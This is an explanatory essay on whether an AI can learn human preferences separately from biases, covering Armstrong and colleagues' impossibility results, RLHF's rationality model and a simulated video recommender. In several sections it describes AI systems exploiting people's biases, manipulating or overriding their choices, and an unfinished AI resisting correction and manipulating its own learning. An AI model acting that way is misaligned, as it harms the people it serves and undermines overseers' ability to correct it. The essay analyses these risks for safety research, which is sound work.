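# Whether an AI could learn human preferences apart from human biases, and whether that would protect people from a capable optimiser

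## Preferences, biases and the behaviour they produce

Preference learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) research that tries to work out what people want from what they do and say, so that a machine can act on it. This is difficult because people's behaviour also reflects their mistakes. Suppose a student sets aside two weeks for a paper, needs longer and misses the deadline. The student may have misjudged the time, or may even have wanted to miss the deadline. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but the right kind of help depends on which is true. An assistant that assumes the first will get the student to start earlier next time, while one that assumes the second will help the student to be late again.

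*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts work a month before a deadline, expects to need two weeks and is still late. Human readers understand this easily because they know the error, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, from their own lives. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students near the end of an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The students predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer did take longer. Because the students tended to underestimate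 the time they needed, someone who knew about this bias could correct for it.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote or co-wrote the main texts on this problem between 2017 and 2022. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that behaviour alone cannot show which explanation of it is right. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) proposed that an AI should learn what people want but not the errors they make. Armstrong (2022) condensed this proposal into one sentence in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*.

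The proposal raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can separate a person's preferences from their biases, and from what information. The second is whether the separation would protect people from a capable optimiser, an AI that is good at finding the actions that best achieve its objective, including actions its designers did not foresee. Such an AI might circumvent people's preferences as easily as it exploits their errors.

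### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which somebody rates one thing above another. The student, for example, prefers a paper on time to a late paper. "Values" here means a person's preferences taken as a whole. A preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so what a person chooses may not match what they prefer.

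A bias is a systematic error in pursuing one's preferences, such as a student's habit of underestimating how long every paper will take. Slips with no consistent direction, such as misreading a calendar once, are not biases. Gorman and Armstrong use a broader term, "irrationality", for any departure from perfectly rational planning.

Armstrong and Mindermann formalise these ideas in a model with a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions the person can take. A policy, written π, gives the person's action in every state. The student's policy covers what the student would do with three weeks left, with three days left, with a broken laptop or with an unexpected extension, whether or not any of these ever happens. A policy therefore contains much more than a record of past behaviour, and no observer has ever seen a complete one.

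Two further objects stand behind the policy. The reward function, written R, is the formal stand-in for preferences: a number for each state and action, higher for what the person likes better. The planner, written p, is the stand-in for the person's rationality and biases together. It is a function that turns a reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π

A decomposition of the observed policy π is any pair of planner p and reward function R that produces it. The student's policy has at least two. In one, R assigns a high reward to papers handed in on time, and p is too optimistic about time. In the other, R assigns a high reward to late papers, and p makes no errors. Both pairs produce the same π, so both perfectly predict what the student will do in every situation.

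The choice between them matters because of what an AI would do next. Regret measures the damage. If V stands for the total reward that a policy can be expected to bring, then

Regret(π, R) = V(best available policy, R) − V(π, R)

Suppose an on-time paper is worth 1 to the student and a late one 0.2. An assistant that has adopted the wrong decomposition arranges for a late paper, which is the best outcome under the reward function it inferred. Under the student's actual reward function, the regret is 0.8.

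### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns high reward. Since behaviour also depends on the planner, inferring the reward function requires an assumption about the planner.

The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, and their errors are random. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of choosing an option c as

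P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ on offer, c included. With two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β R(A)) leaves the logistic formula, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) derives it:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B))))

This two-option form is also called the Bradley–Terry model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The number β represents how rational the person is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this as ranging from completely random choice, when β is zero, to optimal choice, as β approaches infinity.

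Suppose option A is setting aside four weeks for the paper, option B is setting aside two, and A is better for the student by one unit of reward. When β is 1, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the student chooses four weeks. When β is 5, the chance is above 99 per cent. It stays above half for every positive β, so under this model a person can err often but not most of the time.

Real students can make the same mistake repeatedly. If this one sets aside two weeks for nine papers out of ten, the formula fits the record only if β (R(B) − R(A)) equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, where B is the two-week plan. An AI using the formula would conclude that the student prefers that plan, even though the papers are late, and more papers of the same kind would make it more certain. Shah and colleagues make the same criticism of random-error models in general. An AI using such a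 model cannot tell whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

The formula is nonetheless the standard model for training language models on human judgements, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), with β typically a single constant for all judges and all comparisons. The paper proposes lowering β wherever a bias seems likely. This gives a doubtful choice less weight but does not reverse what the AI infers from it, so an AI that had only the nine two-week plans as evidence would become less sure of the wrong answer without reaching the right one.

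### Why developers infer preferences at all

Writing the reward function by hand would avoid these difficulties, if anyone could do it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the designers wanted an AI to race but trained it to get a high score. It never finished the course, and instead exploited a bug that let it collect points by crashing round in circles. For many tasks, nobody can even write down a plausible score. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, asks which of two AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. There is no right answer to check against, as there is for a question about who is president, so developers ask people to judge.

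The most common way to ask people what they prefer is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two responses and pick one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Leading companies still use this method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. Jeon and colleagues show that other behaviour can also provide information about reward if it is treated as a choice among options, such as giving a demonstration, pushing a robot's arm to correct it, or switching a robot off. On their account, even a neat row of shoes by the door is informative, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

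An AI that simply copied the student's policy would hand in its papers late. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers prefer a reward function to imitation when an AI has to outperform people or work in new surroundings. Developers now have similar aims. When OpenAI revised its public guidelines for model behaviour in October 2026, it asked models to understand what users intend and value instead of just following instructions literally, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

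### What people say and what they choose

Researchers can draw on stated preferences, which are what people report when asked. They can also draw on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices by assuming they chose what they wanted.

People leave things out when they state their preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out but did not think to mention. People may also shade their answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions wishes for privacy and status as influences on what they report. If a supervisor asks our student about the deadline, the student will say that it matters a great deal, whether or not that is true.

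Ellis and Huang had 267 subjects choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent received a subject's choices, another received the instructions, and each predicted the subject's picks in 13 new pairs. The first was right 74 per cent of the time and the second 71 per cent. As few as two past choices allowed an agent to predict as well as the instructions did. Much of the gap came from the difficulty of putting preferences into words, since instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same problems worked about as well as the choice data.

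This experiment does not show that choices are the better guide to what people want, because it judged agents against the subjects' own later choices. An agent that reproduced a subject's errors got full credit for them. Some of the lottery pairs were included because people often choose inconsistently between them. Similarly, a record of the student's past plans would predict the next two-week plan very well.

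The economist Paul Samuelson suggested in 1938 defining preferences by choice, with no reference to mental states. By that definition, the student who set aside two weeks for a paper preferred what happened and made no error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely declined to go that far. The student's case shows one good reason not to, because the choice of two weeks reflected both a wish and a false belief about how long papers take.

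Biases can also make people's ratings of AI outputs differ from their preferences. Horter and colleagues cite an experiment about Linda, a fictional woman whose description suggests an activist. Most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Raters who make this error when comparing two answers will consistently reward the wrong one.

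*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. For example, "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They accept that raters probably do have stable preferences where one response is plainly better. On contested matters, there may be less to discover than the formal model implies. Horter and colleagues assume that a true preference lies beneath the biased one, and the notation p(R) = π builds in the same assumption. But the student may have had no settled view of how much the deadline mattered until somebody asked.

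### Four ways to bypass people

Suppose the separation succeeds and an AI has an accurate, clearly labelled R for the student. The student's safety then depends on what the AI is trying to achieve and how much it needs the student to achieve it. An AI bypasses people when it reaches its objective without satisfying their preferences. Imagine an AI that runs a writing service with fee income as its objective.

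It could exploit a bias by selling a cheap two-week package with high charges for running over, which the student will buy because they expect to finish in time. It could change a preference, since a term of well-judged messages might leave the student fond of the service and indifferent to writing alone. It could override a choice by renewing the subscription after the student has cancelled it. Or it could act without the student's cooperation, for instance by drawing its fees directly from a university account, so that nothing the student wants, believes or does affects the outcome.

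Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a formal test that covers some of these cases. An AI is manipulating or overriding a person's preferences when it pushes them towards situations where their policy scores very badly on their own reward function. The package with the overrun charges fits this description. A changed preference is harder to classify, because the verdict depends on whether one applies the student's old reward function or the new one, and because parents, habits and growing up also change preferences without anyone calling it an attack. The test may not cover the raid on the university account, because the student's policy can be as sound as ever and make no difference. Keeping an AI ignorant of people's biases is meant to prevent the overrun charges, but the other three routes do not depend on the student making a mistake.

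## The case for teaching an AI preferences and not biases

An AI that depends on people for money or attention has to give them a reason to provide it. Gorman and Armstrong argue that the kind of reason it can give depends on what information it has about people. Their argument mainly concerns constrained AIs, whose power is limited in some way. Examples include a recommendation system, which can only suggest, a program that can affect the world only through a few permitted channels, and one agent among many in an economy.

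Suppose the fee-seeking AI that runs the writing service knows that the student wants papers on time but knows nothing about the student's errors. It cannot design a contract to exploit errors it does not know about, so it can earn a fee only by offering help worth paying for. Now suppose the AI has the same objective but knows only that the student underestimates how long papers take. It can sell the package with the overrun charges, but it cannot offer good help except by luck, because it does not know what the student would count as good. Gorman and Armstrong write that an AI that knows only preferences "can (and must) offer a decent trade", while one that knows only biases can and must exploit them.

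By this argument, preferences are the safest thing for a constrained AI to know, followed by the policy and then biases. The worst case is an AI that knows only people's biases. The policy falls in the middle because a full account of what people would do shows an AI both how to please them and how to trick them.

The order of learning matters too. An AI that knows someone's biases and policy can usually infer their preferences. (An exception would be if the student set aside two weeks whatever was at stake. The planner would then ignore the reward function, so the AI couldn't infer from the choice of two weeks what the student wanted.) Gorman and Armstrong still advise against teaching an AI about biases first as a step towards preferences, because it would have the means to manipulate people before it knew what they wanted. They would rather have it learn preferences directly.

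### Why the advice also covers an AI that is meant to be aligned

Gorman and Armstrong call an AI aligned if it aims to maximise what people prefer. To do this, it must know their preferences, but developers cannot simply type those in. They have to supply normative assumptions, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is bad. There are far too many assumptions to list, and people are often unaware of making them. Gorman and Armstrong therefore expect developers to add a few, see what the AI does and revise.

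Until that process ends, the AI is pursuing something other than what people want. If it becomes powerful in the meantime, it may resist further corrections. Gorman and Armstrong cite earlier work showing that algorithms that act on their objective while still learning it have an incentive to manipulate the learning. Knowledge of the policy or of biases would help an unfinished AI manipulate its learning. Knowledge of preferences also gives the AI some power, but at least brings its objective closer to what people want.

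There are two justifications for teaching an AI preferences and not biases. Learning preferences early is part of how an AI in development becomes aligned, and learning them makes an honest exchange possible with a constrained AI that will never be aligned. Gorman and Armstrong attach the condition "everything else being equal", and they apply the full ranking, which places the policy above biases, only to the constrained AI.

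### The simulated video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the argument with a simulation in which a recommender receives 1,000 random videos each day and picks one for a user. It scores 1 if the user watches to the end and 0 otherwise. They point out that this objective matches neither the interests of the user, who values time and enjoyment, nor those of the company, which would care more about keeping subscribers or showing advertisements.

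Each video has five features that relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that relate to irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers and listicles. Every feature is a number between 0 and 1. The user has ten matching numbers, five for tastes and five for susceptibility to tricks. Let ΔR be the distance between the user's tastes and the video's preference features, and Δp the distance between the user's susceptibilities and the video's tricks. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

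P(watch) = exp(−ΔR² − Δp²)

A perfect match on all ten features makes watching certain, and the chance falls as either distance grows. The value of the video to the user depends on the first distance alone:

User reward = 10 − 100 ΔR²

Zero stands for whatever else the user would have done with the time, so watching is a gain if ΔR² is below 0.1 and a loss if it is above 0.1.

Suppose two videos are on offer:

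| | ΔR² | Δp² | Chance of watching | Reward if watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.52 | +5 |
| Video B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.74 | −15 |

A recommender that has learned all ten of the user's numbers picks B. Over many such days, B would leave the user about 11 units a day worse off, while A would have left them 2.6 better off. A recommender that has learned only this user's tastes picks A, provided the two videos' tricks work equally well on the average viewer.

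Gorman and Armstrong compared five systems, averaging the results over 150 simulated users. Four of them are designed to get videos watched. One starts with no information about the user, one with the user's preferences, one with the user's irrationalities, and one with both. A system that lacks any of this information learns it by generating a thousand random users and giving more weight to those who fit the real user's record of watching and skipping. It then picks the video that the weighted users are most likely to finish. The fifth system, the aligned one, always picks the video that best fits the user's preferences, whether or not the user is likely to watch it.

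| What the system knows at the start | Videos watched in full | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 40% at first, then rising | A loss, between those in the next two rows |
| Preferences | Between "nothing" and "both" | The smallest loss, which then grows |
| Irrationalities | The same as for preferences | The largest loss, which then shrinks |
| Both | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Preferences, with the aim of satisfying them | About 46% | About +3 |

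The last two rows follow from the formulas. A 77 per cent chance of watching means that the two squared distances add up to about 0.26. The system that models both gains nothing by favouring one kind of match over the other, so each squared distance is about 0.13, slightly past the point where watching becomes a loss. Each video watched leaves the user about 3 units worse off, and the user watches on roughly three days out of four, which gives −2.4. The aligned system finds videos much closer to the user's tastes, each worth about 6.5 units, but it takes no account of tricks, so the user skips more than half of the videos.

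### How much the simulation proves

Preferences and irrationalities raise the watch rate equally because the two distances enter the formula in the same way. The harm differs because only the preference distance enters the user's reward. Swapping the labels, so that the tricks counted as preferences and the tastes as tricks, would leave every watch rate the same but make the two partly informed systems change places in the last column. The simulation therefore shows what follows if some features have value for people and others do not, but it cannot show which features those are. For example, Gorman and Armstrong count cliff-hangers as tricks, but many people like suspense.

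Whether the user gains or loses overall depends on a constant that Gorman and Armstrong chose. If the user's alternatives were slightly less attractive, so that the reward was 15 − 100 ΔR², the system that knows both preferences and irrationalities would make the same choices, but the user would gain about 1.5 a day, even though the system optimises only for watching. The aligned system would still do better, and knowing preferences would still be less harmful than knowing irrationalities.

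The system that "knows only preferences" also has information about biases. It has the formula for watching, and its model of possible users includes susceptibilities as well as tastes. It can therefore predict from the start that tricks will work, and which videos' tricks will work fairly well on most people. It lacks only information about the particular user's weak points. This may help to explain why even this system left its users worse off, a result that fits poorly with the claim that such an AI must offer a decent trade.

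The advantage of knowing only preferences is also temporary. That system starts with videos that suit the user fairly well, learns which tricks work, and then offers worse videos that the user is more likely to finish. The system that knows only irrationalities moves in the opposite direction. All four systems that maximise watching converge on the same loss of about 2.4 units a day. The aligned system has no better information about the user's tastes than the system that knows both, yet its users are more than 5 units a day better off. In this model, the objective accounts for the whole difference in the long run, and starting knowledge affects only how the user fares before then.

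Finally, the simulated users are passive. Their tastes stay the same whatever they watch, so the recommender cannot raise its score by changing what they like, and they never notice being tricked. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that real people may suspect exploitation and try to avoid it, and that exploitation can do harm beyond wasting time.

### Banks and online platforms

Economists have made similar comparisons with customers who can refuse an offer. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) describes a bank without competitors that charges a maintenance fee for each account and another fee for each dollar overdrawn. Some customers overdraw by $2 more than the rest. In one version of the model they do this because they value the convenience, while in the other they do it by accident, for instance by mistiming bills, and do not expect it.

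Suppose these customers make up a quarter of the total. As long as the bank cannot tell who they are, it charges 50 cents per dollar of overdraft in both versions. If it can identify them, its pricing differs between the two versions. Customers who value the convenience will pay for it openly, so the bank makes overdrafts free and raises their maintenance fee to the most they will accept. This is efficient and raises total welfare, but these customers lose the $5 benefit they used to get from having an account.

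Customers who overdraw by accident would refuse a high maintenance fee, since they do not expect to need the overdraft. The bank instead raises their overdraft charge to $2 per dollar. They go from being $1 worse off than without an account to $4 worse off, and total welfare falls.

This supports the central idea behind Gorman and Armstrong's ranking and makes it more precise. People who understand an offer can turn it down, so a bank that knows only their preferences cannot make them worse off than if they had no account, while a bank that knows about their mistakes can. But the first bank only needs to make its offer slightly better than having no account, which most people would not call a decent trade.

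Heidhues and Kőszegi also found a case in which a company's knowledge of its customers' mistakes raises total welfare. Some mobile phone customers cut their calls short to avoid charges for extra minutes, while naive customers end up paying them. A company that can tell the two groups apart has no reason to apply the charge to the careful customers, so they stop cutting their calls short. But under a monopoly the naive customers are worse off, because the company now charges them more.

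An AI that knows about people's errors also does not always have to exploit them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers products of high or low quality. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that buyers see no sign of a problem for a while. The platform uses data on similar customers to learn which products are glossy, but it learns nothing else about quality. Users do not realise that it knows more than they do.

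If the gloss lasts a long time, the platform promotes glossy products. Users' opinion of them keeps rising, as does the price, and users end up worse off than if the platform had known nothing. If the gloss wears off quickly, users soon discover the fault and stop paying, so the platform earns more by steering them towards something better. Users then benefit from the platform's knowledge of what misleads them. Gorman and Armstrong's simulated viewers are in the first situation because they never discover a trick. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a large catalogue makes that situation worse, because the platform has more chances to find something glossy.

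The helpful result depends partly on the model's simplifying assumption that every glossy product is bad. A platform that learns what misleads people therefore also learns something about what they would want to avoid. Real information may often reveal both errors and preferences in this way. For example, an AI would learn about both from a record of purchases that people regretted.

### Keeping knowledge of biases from an AI

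The proposal would achieve little if an AI that had learned people's preferences could quickly work out the rest, and Gorman and Armstrong concede that it could work out a good deal. For example, anyone who knows that a student wants good marks can predict that they will open an email offering free tuition. Preferences therefore reveal much of the policy, although a complete account of preferences and biases contains more information than the policy. In Gorman and Armstrong's worst case, biases are easy to exploit and preferences easily reveal the policy, but the policy reveals little about preferences. An AI in development would then become powerful well before it was even roughly aligned.

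They also worry about what an AI might do with data it already holds. An algorithm has grounded knowledge when it can connect its data to the things the data describe. Their example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches. A program that matches words might count a search about a nose still dripping after a fight as a case of flu.

Armstrong had explained the idea two years earlier in *Syntax, Semantics, and Symbol Grounding, Simplified* (2020), using the example of a complete encyclopaedia in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is useless until someone finds a short text in both Linear A and English. That text contains very little information compared with the encyclopaedia, but it makes the whole encyclopaedia usable.

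The video recommender has an encyclopaedia of this kind. It has access to how long the user watched each video but records only whether the user finished. A person with the same data might reason that users stop at the moment they like least, and look at what was on the screen. Gorman and Armstrong imitated this reasoning by giving one version of the system one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, each time the user rejected a video. This version began no better than the one given no information about the user, but it soon overtook the versions given only preferences or only irrationalities, and approached the one given both. Because the same number can be drawn more than once, collecting all ten takes about 29 rejections on average.

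They call the danger an overhang. An algorithm could gather data for years without being able to interpret them, then become much more powerful as soon as it could. So developers cannot keep an AI ignorant of biases just by leaving out material about them, because any system able to interpret ordinary records of behaviour could learn about biases from those records.

Armstrong thought in 2020 that the symbols of OpenAI's GPT language models were almost certainly ungrounded. Grounded or not, language models can now predict some human errors. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people work through classic decision problems with a chatbot. The participants' choices showed framing effects, in which the wording of the options changes the choice, and status quo bias, in which people favour the option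 presented as the existing arrangement. Some of these effects were stronger after a more demanding conversation. The researchers then gave language models each participant's demographic details and earlier dialogue, and asked them to predict that person's choice. Accuracy varied by problem, but the predictions showed the same biases as the participants' choices, including the effect of the demanding conversation.

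To predict a person's biased choices, an AI must know that person's policy, which is not the same as having the biases labelled as biases. But the labels are not hard to find, since Pilli and Nallur note that researchers have catalogued more than 200 biases, and language models learn from text like these catalogues.

A trial with 233 participants suggests that explicit instruction in biases may add little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One tried to help them, one had a hidden aim, and one had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. The agent with only the hidden aim swayed people as effectively as the one with the tactics. The model may have already learned such tactics, or the tactics may have been unnecessary. In either case, withholding the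 list would not have protected the participants. To apply Gorman and Armstrong's advice to a language model, developers would have to remove what the model has already learned about biases, or filter it out of the training text beforehand.

### Whether to model people at all

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would avoid teaching some AI systems even human preferences. They argue that an accurate model of people, whatever its purpose, is close to a tool for manipulating them. They imagine asking an AI to design a city's transit system. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good to human inspectors probably is good. But if it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI used that knowledge, so the inspectors' approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

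Knowledge of preferences can also make an accident worse. If a programming error reversed the sign of the objective, an AI built to satisfy people's preferences would work to frustrate them, while one built to solve puzzles would only fail at puzzles. And if an AI cares about what people value, anyone who wants to pressure it can threaten those things. Gorman and Armstrong's ranking does not address these risks, which arise even if the AI knows nothing about biases.

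Their simulation offers a partial reply. The recommender that began with no knowledge of its user did more harm than the one that knew the user's preferences, because it had the same objective and learned about the user anyway. Starting without knowledge of people therefore gives little protection when the task itself supplies it. Kumar and Garrabrant have in mind tasks that supply much less, such as proving theorems, and they admit it is unclear how to turn success at such tasks into a future that people would want. They also think developers should model people very well or, if they consider that too dangerous, not at all. Gorman and Armstrong want something in between, an AI that knows as much as possible about people's preferences and as little as possible about their biases. To build one, developers would first need a way to tell the two apart.

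## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

The behaviour of the student with the late papers can be decomposed into preferences and biases in at least two ways, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that more observation would not show which is right. They assume the AI has the student's complete policy and a complete description of the environment, which is far more than any real observer could have. Such an AI can predict everything the student will do, so it has nothing left to learn by watching, yet every possible reward function still fits the student's behaviour.

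Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward changes neither the best behaviour nor the ranking of outcomes, so that ambiguity is harmless. Two different reward functions can also make the same behaviour best in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough other environments. If the agent may be irrational, watching it elsewhere may not help, because any reward function can explain what the agent does everywhere when paired with some pattern of errors.

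### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that turns every reward function, including R, into π.

Suppose someone proposes that the student wants only to collect bus tickets. If we pair that reward function with a planner that produces the student's actual policy whatever reward function it is given, the pair correctly predicts every late night and missed deadline. It implies that the student is extremely bad at collecting tickets, but no observation contradicts it.

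The theorem also implies that for any planner capable of producing the policy π, some reward function makes it do so. An AI that starts by assuming people are perfectly rational will therefore find preferences that match their behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They also put it in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, an AI would calculate

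P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The last term is the probability that the person has planner p. Without it the calculation cannot begin, and behaviour does not supply it.

### Five explanations of one student

A small example shows what the competing pairs look like. The student is in one of two states, four weeks left or one week left, and can work or wait in each. Time passes whatever the student does, so the value of a policy is the sum of the rewards from the two states. The student's policy π is to wait with four weeks left and work with one week left.

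Most people would say that the student wants to get the paper done and is too optimistic about time. In the formal model, R gives 1 for working and 0 for waiting in both states. With four weeks left, the planner waits whatever the rewards are, because it represents a student who expects one week to be enough. With one week left, it picks the action with the higher reward. This planner and R form the intended pair, the one that matches human judgement.

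Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs directly from the policy and call them degenerate:

- The indifferent planner produces π from any reward function, and the reward function that goes with it is zero everywhere. The student wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The greedy planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever the student does in each state and 0 to anything else. The student wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs.
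- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is −R_π. The student dislikes everything they do and always fails to avoid it.

They obtain one more pair by negating the intended one. For any planner p, they define −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Two minus signs cancel, so

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

In the negated pair, the student would rather not work, so waiting with four weeks left is a success and working with one week left is the mistake.

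All five pairs predict the student's behaviour perfectly. The table shows what an AI would arrange if it maximised each pair's reward function, and the student's regret if the intended pair is the true one.

| Pair | Reward with four weeks left | Reward with one week left | What the AI arranges | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Work 1, wait 0 | Work 1, wait 0 | Work, then work | 0 |
| Indifferent planner | Work 0, wait 0 | Work 0, wait 0 | Anything | 0 to 2 |
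| Greedy planner | Work 0, wait 1 | Work 1, wait 0 | Wait, then work | 1 |
| Anti-greedy planner | Work 0, wait −1 | Work −1, wait 0 | Work, then wait | 1 |
| Negated | Work −1, wait 0 | Work −1, wait 0 | Wait, then wait | 2 |

The AI helps the student go on as before if it uses the greedy pair, but if it uses the negated pair, it makes sure the paper never gets written, which is the worst result available.

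### How much an AI could lose

An AI that knew it was ignorant might look for a cautious policy that does reasonably well whatever the student wants. There is a limit to how well this can work. If π now stands for the AI's own policy, then

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. Theorem 1 implies that the AI cannot rule out that reward function.

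The reason is again a pair of opposites. Take any reward function R and its negative. A policy that earns 3 under R earns −3 under −R, so when the two regrets are added, the AI's own score cancels out:

Regret(π, R) + Regret(π, −R) = (best value under R) − (worst value under R)

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half that gap or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

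In the student's case, if each reward can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 4. An AI that tosses a coin in each state never has an expected regret above 2, since on average it makes the better choice half the time. Under the bound, no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret without an assumption about the planner, even if the AI knows the student's behaviour perfectly.

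Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved the bound in 2017 for an AI whose reward signal is corrupted in an unknown way. A conference reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper pointed this out and said that a planner that distorts preferences plays the same role as a fault that distorts a reward signal. The reviewer advised them to emphasise their other result, about simplicity, more strongly as the new and important one.

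### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often have many explanations that fit the same data. Every sunrise so far fits both the theory that the sun will rise tomorrow and the theory that it won't. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, usually rules out the implausible ones. It is also the usual way around "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no method of learning succeeds without some assumption about the world. One would expect it to rule out the theory that the ticket collector is incompetent as well.

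To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A million nines have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to list them. The complexity of a planner-reward pair is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

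They begin with the simplest pair that fits the policy. Anyone who has a program for that pair can add a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", and get a program for π. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Anyone who has a program for π can then turn it into a degenerate pair just as cheaply. For the indifferent planner, the extra instruction is to ignore the reward function and follow π. The greedy pair needs an instruction to give 1 to whatever π does, and a short search for the largest number. Putting the two steps together,

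K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is complexity and c is the length of the added instructions. A program for everything a person would do in every situation would be enormous, and c would be tiny beside it. The degenerate pairs are thus among the simplest explanations of human behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to the negated pair, (−p, −R). Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, and so does turning it back, so the two pairs can differ only slightly in complexity. Favouring simpler explanations therefore does little to help an AI distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

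These proofs assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stood for the intended pair and every other pair took pages to write. Computer scientists have no agreed definition that excludes such languages. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language can briefly express a few basic operations, such as negating a number or searching for a maximum, and ordinary languages can. Someone would also have to know the intended pair already to design a language that made it short.

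Changing the measure of simplicity does not make the razor work either. For example, one might penalise explanations that take long to compute by adding the running time, or its logarithm, to the length of the program. This would seem to count against the greedy pair, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for each possible action to compare their rewards. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so it avoids the penalty. The greedy and anti-greedy planners also avoid it if they can read the code of the reward function, because that code contains the policy and they can run it directly.

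Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that both parts should be about equally complex. This requirement excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture in which the student is indifferent with four weeks left and greedy with one week left.

### What remains a conjecture

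None of this proves that Occam's razor picks a degenerate pair over the intended one. That would require showing that the intended pair is clearly more complex than the simplest pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they label the claim a conjecture. It would be hard to prove without a formal definition of "reasonable", which here means "in line with human judgements about rationality", and such a definition would largely solve the problem. A theorem in their first submission assumed that a person's biases are complex even to someone who has the policy. The reviewer who brought up Everitt's theorem called this a strong assumption that the paper had not justified, but Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

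The argument for the conjecture begins with the amount of detail the intended pair must contain. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Besides labelling this effect, called anchoring, as a bias, the intended pair has to specify how strong it is, for which people, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must do this for every bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs have almost nothing to specify. Under the greedy pair, for example, the student's error is zero everywhere.

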